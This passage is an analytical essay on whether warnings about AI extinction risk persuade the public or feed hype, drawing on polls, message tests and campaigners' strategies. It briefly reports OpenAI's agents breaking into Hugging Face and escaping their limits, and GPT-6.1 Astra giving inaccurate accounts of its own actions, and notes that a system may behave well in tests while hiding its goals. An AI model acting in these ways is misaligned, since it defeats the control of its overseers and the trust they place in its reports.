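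Funding and sales figures are even easier to misread. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after the GPT-2 warning. The publicity may have helped, but Microsoft also had a commercial reason to invest in a company that could build such a model. An impressive model attracts customers and also gives its maker something to warn about, so sales would rise after the warning even if no customer had heard it.

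A better method is to compare two companies with similar products, only one of which gave a warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company's sales rise from $100 million to $150 million in the quarter after its warning, while sales at a rival that has an equally capable model but gave no warning rise from $100 million to $145 million. If the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the warning accounts for only $5 million of the $50 million increase. If the rival had grown faster, that would suggest the warning drove customers away.

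Comparing sales of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would not be fair, even though Epoch found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version and did not put it on general sale. The companies could run a much better test by sending some potential customers a description of a model that mentions its dangers and others a description that does not, then recording who buys. If they have done this, they have not published the results.

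### Speakers with nothing to sell

Most of the rewards Ng lists do not apply to a teacher or volunteer who explains AI risk in her spare time. She has no competitors to burden with regulation and no shares to sell. But she may enjoy attention, and praise could lead her to make stronger claims, as Ng described. An organisation that relies on donations, or an author with a book to promote, also has a financial interest, but it does not usually depend on AI companies doing well. Hinton's resignation from Google is modest evidence of his sincerity, since he gave up his position to speak freely, but he was 75 and said his age was one reason he left.

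Evidence that OpenAI benefited from a warning would therefore not show that an independent speaker was insincere, but it could suggest that her warnings have a similar effect. If investors respond to the idea that AI is powerful, they may also respond when she expresses it, perhaps more readily because she appears to have nothing to gain. The risk of adding to hype is greatest when she repeats a company's untested claims about its own model, because she then lends the company some of her credibility.

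Little is known about how much it matters who gives the warning. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys of thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. Respondents trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they worried that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. When an AI scientist gives a warning, listeners may already agree with her about the danger and distrust her because of it. The surveys did not test whether people believe a warning more when it comes from someone else.

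*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) did compare sources, but for labels on false news. Its 2,049 participants saw warnings from a social media platform, other users, fact checkers or an AI system. All four lowered trust in the false information, and the AI label was modestly more effective than the others. That advantage came from people with little trust in news organisations. Among people who trusted them highly, the AI label worked no better than the rest. The best source for a warning about AI may also depend on the audience.

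A direct test would be to show people the same warning about AI under the name of a company's chief executive, a university researcher or a local teacher, then ask them whether they would invest in the company. If the executive's name made people more willing to invest and the teacher's did not, the charge that the warning is marketing would apply to the executive but not the teacher.

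## Whether years of warnings moved public opinion and action

Kestin and Soares found at Harvard that one talk can change what its audience believes that evening. To do much good, warnings must also reach people who would never go to such a talk, have a lasting effect on them, and lead some of them to act. Opinion polls can show whether a country's beliefs have changed since the warnings began, and whether people care enough about AI for politicians to notice.

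### Concern about AI since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who gave each answer.

| Date of poll | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 18 | 45 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 15 | 46 |
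| July–August 2023 | 52 | 10 | 36 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 11 | 38 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 10 | 38 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 9 | 37 |

The 2021 question used slightly different words, describing AI as computer programs that learn to do human tasks.

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. In those months the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared and Hinton left Google, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time. Concern has barely changed since then, despite three more years of letters, books and resignations. The later changes of a point or two could be chance, since the 2026 poll of 3,488 people has a margin of error of 1.8 points.

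Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a second series, in which the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Only 9 per cent now think it does more good than harm, and 52 per cent think it does equal amounts of each. The national share who see more harm than good is about where it was in 2023, but adults under 30 have become much more negative, with their share rising from 30 to 47 per cent over the three years.

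Neither question mentions extinction, but YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In late 2024, 36 per cent were very or somewhat concerned, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. YouGov's figure was 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent that June, three months before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. The figure was 41 per cent in a later YouGov survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, but that question was about "a technology" rather than AI, so the result isn't comparable with the earlier ones.

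On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, 30 points above the figure from 15 months earlier. Within weeks, a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Both results can be right, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may well be concerned about it without calling the risk high. The 30-point difference therefore may not mean that fear of extinction rose by that much.

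Our World in Data notes that pollsters have seldom repeated the same questions about AI over long periods, which makes changes in opinion hard to measure. The best available series suggest that general concern rose sharply in 2023 and then levelled off. Fear of extinction rose in the first half of 2025 and may have risen again in 2026.

### Whether the public already thinks AI is powerful

The saturation argument depends on whether most people already believe that AI will be powerful, and on jobs, they do. In Pew's June 2026 poll, 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. In Gallup's poll, 79 per cent expected the same over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025. The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose even faster in Quinnipiac University's polling (2026), from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent the following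 March. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) reports that nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

Americans are not very impressed by the AI they have now. Gallup asked them in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. In 2026 they still rated it worse at every task. The share who thought so fell by seven points for driving a car and five for giving medical advice, but most of those who changed their minds now think AI does these things about as well as people. Homework help was the only task for which more Americans than before thought AI was better.

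The two sets of answers are compatible because a cheap system can replace a clerk without being better than her, so the job polls cannot show how many people expect AI to surpass humans at nearly everything. The saturation argument therefore works for the claim that AI will disrupt the economy, but a warning about superintelligence may still be new to much of its audience.

The polls also show little public excitement about AI. The share of Americans who feel more excited than concerned has fallen from 15 to 9 per cent since December 2022. In the ABC News and Washington Post poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society, and only 34 per cent saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier. If warnings have fed hype, they haven't done so by making the average American enthusiastic. National polls are little guide to investors' views, though, because investors are too few to affect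 the results.

Karnofsky's competition frame is harder to find in the polls. A survey that Gallup ran with SCSP, an American think tank concerned with technological competition, found that Americans wanted their country to advance in AI and to keep rules for safety. Majorities supported regulation, independent testing by experts, and cooperation between countries. Many people evidently hold parts of both frames, though respondents did not have to choose between them.

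### Agreement and salience

Support for regulation is broad and growing. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that 66 per cent wanted more regulation of AI, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans in favour. That was six points more than in December 2025, and only 12 per cent wanted less. A poll that autumn found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In the same poll, eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Quinnipiac University found 86 per cent in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies.

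*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The same voters could say that about prices, health care and crime, so a ranking of issues better shows how much AI matters to them. Navigator Research found that more Americans than before want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but that it still comes behind inflation and the economy.

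AI ranked low in other countries too, at least in 2025. That June, the Seismic Foundation, a group that tries to build public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

Less than two weeks before the November 2026 midterms, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* reported that AI and data centre construction had become important issues in the race for Ohio governor and the Senate races in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from Trump's approach. About two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the country.

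Residents can see a large data centre going up near their homes and may object to it without thinking about extinction. Their opposition could still slow AI, because companies need data centres to train and run their models. Extinction warnings deserve little credit for such a slowdown unless they helped turn people against data centres, and none of these polls measured whether they did.

Campaigners can also go to politicians directly. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, describes one such effort in Britain, led by Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, through the campaign group ControlAI. Ahmed reports that politicians in London increasingly agree that AI threatens national and global security. If a few dozen legislators can change a law, warnings could succeed without a mass movement. But "security threat" is also the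 description most likely to appeal to officials who want to win the AI race.

### What else could have changed people's minds

Several events could have caused the 14-point rise in concern about AI that Pew Research Center measured in 2023, so the warnings might explain all of it or none of it. The level trend since then is equally hard to interpret, because warnings could make some people worry more while people who find chatbots useful may worry less, and the two effects could cancel out. Americans were using chatbots more than ever in February 2026, according to Pew.

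Pew finished its latest poll on 28 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in can't have affected the answers. The September and October polls came after the break-in, Amodei's call for a slowdown, and long newspaper coverage of both. An incident also makes an old warning more believable. Someone who ignored warnings in 2023 that AI could escape control might remember them when she reads that some agents have done so, and nobody could tell whether the warnings or the incident had changed her mind.

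In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent in one year. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) notes that worry about job loss has appeared throughout Pew's research, even among teenagers, while experts debate in the press whether AI destroys jobs or creates them. People looking for their first job have good reason to follow that debate. Fear for their careers probably explains more of the change among young adults than fear of extinction does. But some of the news about jobs consists of warnings from AI executives, including the Amodei forecast that many Britons believed.

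Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same people repeatedly, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania already does. Its *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers 1,241 Americans interviewed in both February–March and June–July 2026. If such a survey also recorded what people had read about AI, researchers could compare those who first came across an extinction warning between the two interviews with those who had not. But people who were already becoming worried might be more likely to read warnings. A campaign could avoid this problem by advertising in randomly chosen towns, then polling both those towns and others.

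### A search for signs of distraction

Public opinion also bears on the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi found that a few headlines about extinction did not make readers less worried about present harms, but months of news coverage might have a different effect. The 2023 analysis cited by Swoboda and colleagues looked outside the laboratory, at government policy, Google searches, social media followers and charitable grants after existential risk became prominent that spring. It also considered a parallel with environmentalism.

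The analysis of searches used a statistical model to try to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. A large rise in searches about existential risk (one standard deviation) went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most other subjects, the effect was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The results depend on the assumption that no hidden influence affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely, because a lawsuit or a new product could easily change what people look up about copyright and extinction in the same week.

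Critics of existential-risk talk appear to have gained from the attention. Bender, Whittaker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all gained Twitter followers faster during or soon after the wave of coverage. The Ford Foundation also increased its funding for the Algorithmic Justice League, from $570,000 over five years, granted in 2021, to $1.33 million over three years, granted in August 2023. That raised the annual amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. But foundations often take months to decide on grants, so the 2023 grant may reflect the foundation's views before the extinction statement.

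The strongest sign that existential risk was distracting from present harms came from Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk were related to existential risk. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. The analyst, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the existential-risk side, considered each kind of evidence weak on its own. Taken together, the evidence makes a large and immediate loss of attention to present harms unlikely, but it covers only a few months and would not show a slow shift in what researchers choose to study.

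### The case for talking about concrete harms

People who want AI regulated have begun to ask whether extinction is the right subject for a mass campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, is the fullest argument that it is not. Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation wrote it with colleagues from the foundation, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State. They accept that AI could cause extinction, but argue that three years of prominent warnings about it have failed to produce sustained mobilisation and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

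Trippenbach and colleagues rely mainly on Google searches to show that the warnings failed. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out in May 2023, but from a very low base, and the British summit that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. This suggests that his death made more people curious about regulation than all the open letters had. But searching for a topic isn't the same as acting on it politically, and people can support a campaign without searching for it. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that searches are a limited measure and that donations or membership figures, which they did not count, would be better.

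They offer three psychological reasons for the failure:

- People who are reminded of death tend to defend their existing view of the world and to dismiss whatever reminded them.
- People underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, so a forecast of very fast progress in AI feels unrealistic to them.
- People engage best with information that they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

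All three reasons come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that no experiment has shown these effects in messages about AI. The first reason also fits the paper's examples badly. The story of a teenager's suicide is about death, and parents paid close attention to it. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, showed mass death, and Trippenbach and colleagues count it as a success. They explain that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That supports the third reason, the need for a personal connection, but doesn't explain why the first fits badly.

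Their best original evidence is a message test, which aimed to find out what would make people most likely to take action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, they saw four messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children scored nearly as high and most consistently, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

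Forcing people to choose stops them from calling everything important, but it shows only the order of the messages and not the size of the gaps between them. Nobody in the test signed anything, but suppose, with invented figures, that a message about jobs would persuade 30 people in 1,000 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 25. The test could give the same ranking if the extinction message would persuade only one. A campaigner who talked about extinction instead of jobs would lose few signatures in the first case and nearly all of them in the second.

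Each theme also had only three messages, so a single clumsy one can lower the whole theme's result. This happened to mental health, because people disliked a line in which the speaker said a chatbot therapist had made them doubt what was real. The paper's summary overstates the result when it says that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, since it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

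The focus groups also raise a doubt about the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to those jobs with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore win the test but lead people to retrain rather than contact their legislators.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over present harms will lead to rules that also guard against catastrophe. Anger about chatbots and suicide, for instance, could bring in safety tests before release, independent audits, and legal liability for developers. They compare this with how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single environmental agenda. They offer no data on whether this would happen with AI, and they concede that a campaign might achieve only age limits for chatbots.

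### Other tests of messages

Ng reports a similar ranking in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter that objects to campaigners searching for whatever message will turn people against AI. He says a British group tested many messages in a large study and found that claims that AI will cause human extinction had largely failed. Messages about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage worked better, and those about job loss and harm to children motivated people to act. He doesn't name the group or the study, or give the sample size, wording or scores, so readers can't tell from his letter how much less effective the extinction message was.

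Ng thinks the warnings failed because people who favour AI development argued against the extinction claim and "beat it back". If he is right, psychological barriers had little to do with the failure. But the polls of autumn 2026 suggest that the defeat was at most partial, since a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction and far more expressed concern.

Two other tests covered how to build a message as well as which subject to choose. For Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, people in Britain rated the persuasiveness of five policy messages as they heard them. The strongest named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. In the United States, the research company Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and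 liberal dial tests* (2026), one story in favour of safety rules worked with all the groups. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophes.

This is a reason to keep discussing catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack was a real event in which AI agents escaped their limits, which warnings had lacked in 2025. The story also starts with harm, whereas Karnofsky's conversation opened with how powerful AI could become, so listeners may be less likely to come away merely impressed. However, focus groups are too small to represent a country, and people who agree in front of a researcher may do nothing afterward.

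### Fear and the power to act

Fear appeals are messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people. Psychologists have studied them for decades, mostly in health. In one influential theory, by the communication scholar Kim Witte, frightened people try to reduce the danger if they think they can. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the danger is exaggerated. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have generally found that fear appeals change behaviour more when they also give people something effective to do.

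Under Witte's theory, extinction messages may instead do badly because people can bear the thought of death but see nothing they could do to prevent it. The extinction statement, for instance, included no request to its readers. A simple experiment could compare the two explanations by showing people the same extinction message with or without a specific request, such as a petition for a named bill, and counting who signs. If the request made a large difference, then having nothing to do was a large part of the problem.

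Trippenbach and colleagues judged all 18 messages by the same kinds of action, so the lack of a request cannot fully explain their result. People might reasonably think, though, that a petition could make a company protect children from its chatbot but could not stop several countries from building superintelligence.

Findings from health research apply only partly to AI. A smoker can remove much of her own risk by quitting. A citizen can easily write to her legislator about AI, but her letter will almost certainly not change the outcome unless thousands of others write too. She has to believe that other people will act and that governments can control the technology if they do. Most smokers also accept that smoking is dangerous, because doctors agree that it is and many families have seen the harm, whereas experts still disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. Health researchers usually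 measure whether people changed their own habits, which is a poor guide to whether they will take part in a political campaign for years.

Most people who hear a warning cannot join the AI race, but a rich founder or a minister can, and may see building AI first as a more effective response than a petition. Altman's 2015 proposal to Musk fits this pattern, since he feared AI but doubted that anyone could stop its development.

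## How communicators weigh the harm and choose what to say

A speaker who warns the public can't keep future company founders or government ministers from listening, but she can choose which claims to make, how fully to explain them and whom to approach first. People who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe have made these choices very differently, largely because they disagree about whether it is worse to leave listeners with half the argument or to leave most people unaware of the danger.

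### Explaining how AI could harm its makers

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky was reluctant to see people spread two messages on their own: that AI will soon be hugely important, and that AI is dangerous, with little explanation of why. Either could lead listeners to join the race, like the friend in his story. He preferred communicators to explain how a system could turn against the people who made it, and why one that behaves well in tests may still be unsafe. He illustrated the second point with Lance Armstrong, a cyclist who seemed unusually free of performance-enhancing drugs because he hid his drug use so well.

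Karnofsky wanted listeners to understand enough to hold their own in a detailed discussion. Few people learn that much from one video, so he recommended talking repeatedly to people who already hear from the speaker often. He had taken similar care with his earlier essays on AI, calling the series "The Most Important Century" partly because he expected such a long time frame to be less exciting to the people he worried about. He discussed misaligned AI before how soon powerful AI might arrive. He also accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them, hoping that hosts who came to him would cover the subject thoroughly. He did not claim to have got every trade-off right.

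This approach limits the audience. One reader complained that following Karnofsky's post properly meant reading five or ten others. Campaigners who want to reach millions have turned to video creators instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an event in Berkeley where people who normally made videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on spreading the message that rogue AI could wipe out humanity.

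Whether Karnofsky's advice is better depends partly on how much harm a half-informed person does compared with the good an informed person does. As an invented example, suppose a viral video leaves 1,000 people understanding the whole argument and 4,000 remembering only that AI will be powerful, while a short course leaves 80 who understand it all and 20 who remember only that AI will be powerful. If each half-informed person does a tenth as much harm as an informed person does good, the video does nearly eight times as much net good as the course. If each does half as much harm, the video does more harm than good, while the course is still worthwhile. Nobody has measured this ratio, but it has probably fallen for the general public since 2023, because AI companies now tell everyone that AI is powerful anyway.

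### Stating the danger plainly

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, wants as many people as possible to hear that superintelligence would kill them. The goal of its 2024 communications strategy was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. The main audience was policymakers and their staff. MIRI also wanted to reach the advisers they consult, especially those with national security experience, and the public, because elected politicians notice what the public demands.

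MIRI gave three reasons for being blunt. First, many other organisations were already making a softer case, though some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. Second, it thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. Third, it thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI accepted that some officials might dismiss it or stop inviting it to meetings, but it expected its reputation for candour to last.

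This message is somewhat more specific than the vague one Karnofsky feared, because it includes the claim that the makers would lose control. A minister who fully believes the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no reason to build superintelligence first. The risk is that a minister will believe only part of it and conclude that superintelligence is possible but his own engineers would be more careful.

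Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argued that softening the message can also backfire. He described a dinner at which people worried about AI told an elected official only that future systems might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares used "courage" to mean naming what one believes is the main problem, which a speaker can do politely and while admitting that others disagree.

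Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, the California bill on the largest AI models that Newsom vetoed. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly weaker bill might have become law, while Soares thought SB 1047 had been too timid. He pointed out that JD Vance, now the US vice president, had said regulation would protect established technology companies from new competitors. To Soares, this showed that politicians saw an industry seeking favourable rules rather than a threat of extinction. He also thought that asking for annual safety reports made people doubt that the bill's supporters expected everyone to die. He admitted that the veto fitted both explanations.

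Soares's better evidence came from people who read his book before publication. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national-security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. This suggests that blunt language doesn't automatically repel such people, but the group was small, and praising a book is a much smaller commitment than supporting a treaty. None of the members of Congress who praised the book privately had been willing to do so in public. Kestin and Soares found at Harvard that a plain warning can also persuade some of the people who choose to hear it.

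ControlAI, a British campaign group, has tried warning legislators plainly about extinction risk. Its co-founder Gabriel Alfour argues in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) that most politicians have never heard of the risk and are easy to persuade once they have. The group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign. One reader counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters. He searched for public remarks on AI by five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. The campaign shows that some politicians will put their names to such a warning, but not yet that they will spend political capital on it.

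Plain warnings may also frighten people without giving them anything useful to do. Transformer suggests that one violent attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn fear into political action. It is hard to know how much any message influenced one attacker, but the possibility is a reason for communicators to ask people for lawful action and explicitly reject violence.

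### Starting with present harms

Other campaigners begin with jobs, children or the local effects of data centres. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that Americans ranked extinction messages as the least likely to prompt action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports a similar result from a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults by the research group Social Change Lab. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, though the post does not break the signatures down by message.

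Starting with present harms helps communicators who worry about hype, because a story about a chatbot that endangers a child doesn't require listeners to believe that AI will become all-powerful. This approach may also produce more durable laws. The post compares AI safety with Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew partly out of public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had been recommended harmful content by Instagram. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, but child safety had support in every major party, and the government strengthened the Act instead.

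Campaigners risk getting the wrong law. A ban on companion chatbots for children, for example, would not stop a company from training a superintelligent system for its own use. Pressure over jobs and misinformation could lead to restrictions on the products companies sell but not on the most dangerous research. The founder also worries that the issue could split along party lines. He hopes that parents who first learn about companion chatbots will go on to ask why companies can't make AI reliably safe, but he has no data on how many do.

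### The cost of warning too early

People can stop heeding a true warning if the danger takes too long to arrive. In 2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, worried that campaigners had succeeded too soon. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away. He feared that by 2028 people would have enjoyed AI's benefits and seen some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 would then look silly, and the politicians who had repeated it would be embarrassed. Leaders might stop listening just as the real danger approached.

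One reader replied that AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would think the warnings foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. Another reader expected the opposite, because people who use AI every day without being harmed may conclude that it is safe.

So far, events have mostly supported the first reader. AI kept improving, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* says his claims were not new, and suggests that growing unease about AI may explain why they had such an effect. MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. Coxon's warning would probably have met more indifference if the earlier ones had destroyed the speakers' credibility.

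Critics still accuse people who warn about AI risk of crying wolf. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) lists years of warnings about mass unemployment and loss of control and concludes that "None of that has come to pass". This is too sweeping, since the Hugging Face attack was a loss of control, though a limited one. But 2028 has not yet arrived, and nothing close to extinction has happened.

Recent warnings also name earlier dates. Prospect reports that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributes a similar figure to an Anthropic whistleblower, but for 2030. Readers could easily confuse the two forecasts and hold both against the researchers if humanity survives past 2030.

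If a date passes without catastrophe, listeners should lose little confidence in a researcher who had called one possible but unlikely. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the risk of catastrophe by 2030 is 10 per cent, as a researcher claims, or zero, as a critic claims. If the date passes safely, her confidence in the researcher's estimate should fall only from 50 to about 47 per cent. If he had put the risk at 90 per cent, it should fall to about 9 per cent. A speaker who wants to keep her credibility should therefore give her actual estimate and repeat that she does not know the date. Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended saying that dangerous AI might be more than a decade away, but that choices made now could still have lasting effects.

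She can also name smaller events that people could check for before any catastrophe. In 2023, Karnofsky wrote that existing AI systems did not really deceive people in the way he feared. By 2026, OpenAI had found that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. This is far less serious than a system hiding its goals until it can seize power, but intermediate signs like this could make a longer-term warning more believable.

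Being wrong about such details can also make a speaker less credible. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* argued that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI and had underestimated the importance of computing power. Someone who is wrong about how AI will develop can still be right that it is dangerous, but listeners who can't assess the argument may reasonably judge it by the speaker's record. A writer at MIRI acknowledged this in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*: "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not". Careful checking was one reason the team had published so little.

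Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places AI in a long line of feared catastrophes that have not destroyed civilisation, including nuclear war and overpopulation. This history is a reason for caution about new predictions, but people may escape a disaster because they acted on the warning or were lucky. Waiting for certainty also has a downside. Alfour thinks the community told the public and politicians about ten years too late, when the AI companies already had a head start.

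### True messages and messages that work

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng objects to campaigners who search for whatever message will turn people against AI. He makes an exception for people who sincerely fear extinction, because he respects their honesty even though he deeply disagrees with them. As a warning, he cites oil companies that spread fear of nuclear power, and he blames the resulting lack of nuclear plants for millions of early deaths from air pollution.

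Testing messages is common on both sides. Social Change Lab sought $52,750 for a project called *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026) tested which arguments about AI changed people's attitudes in *Persuasion with Precision*, a consultancy's report subtitled "Winning the AI Argument in the UK". Testing a message does not change whether it is true. A doctor might test two accurate leaflets to see which one persuades more patients to take their medicine, and nobody would call the better leaflet propaganda.

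Using the results becomes dishonest when a campaigner chooses claims she does not believe or hides her main reason for making them. If she fears extinction and also thinks chatbots harm children, she can honestly begin with children. Telling a town that data centres will drain its wells would be dishonest if she thinks they use little water. Campaigners may be tempted to exaggerate environmental harms because these scored highest in Social Change Lab's trial. Ng says that the public already greatly overestimates the environmental damage from data centres, but his letter gives no figures for this, so a campaigner would need to check it herself.

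The case is harder when every statement is true but the emphasis misleads. One commenter on Alfour's post called ControlAI's past campaign against deepfakes misleading and suspected that the group had exaggerated the harm because it wanted to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and said its arguments were in the campaign's report. Outsiders can't settle what the group believed, but a speaker can ask herself whether her listeners would feel deceived if they learned why she had chosen the subject. If they would, she should tell them. Soares's standard is stricter. He thinks someone who fears superintelligence should not talk only about terrorists and bioweapons. He and Ng largely agree on this point, because both want people to argue from their actual concerns.

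A speaker might also try to avoid hype by playing down what AI can do. If she expects AI to become extremely powerful but tells people it is only a clever autocomplete, she misleads them, just as she would by exaggerating. They may prepare less for the danger, and they will have reason to distrust her once they see a system do what she implied was impossible. This problem doesn't arise for critics who sincerely think AI is weak, or for a nurse who talks about chatbots' medical errors without mentioning superintelligence, since her audience won't take her silence as a forecast.

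Precision protects against hype better than understatement does. Speakers can say which system did what, who tested it and where it failed, and they can separate what they have seen from what they predict. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected Coxon's forecast but thought Coxon could usefully testify to what people inside the companies believed. Marcus complained that journalists rarely make this distinction.

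The same applies to probabilities. In an Irish Times interview, the philosopher Carissa Véliz compares two forecasts. Nine forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while 89 superforecasters and other experts gave a 0.38 per cent chance that it would cause extinction by 2100. She concludes that people learn little about the world from such numbers and that paying attention to them does more harm than good. The forecasts cover different outcomes and dates, so the disagreement is somewhat smaller than it seems. Even so, a speaker who quotes only the number closest to her own view hides the disagreement from people who need to know about it.

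### Four audiences

The same statement can do good with one audience and harm with another. An executive's prediction that AI will replace office workers suggests savings to an investor and unemployment to a clerk. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* notes that such predictions reached people other than investors. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can also advertise AI's power.

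Security officials are the hardest audience to judge. After Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to superintelligence, an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. According to Soares, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends thought this meant Vance was intent on racing, while Soares was encouraged that he was considering the real problem. Both readings are possible, since Vance understood the danger but saw no safe way for the US to stop alone. He needed to hear how two countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement.

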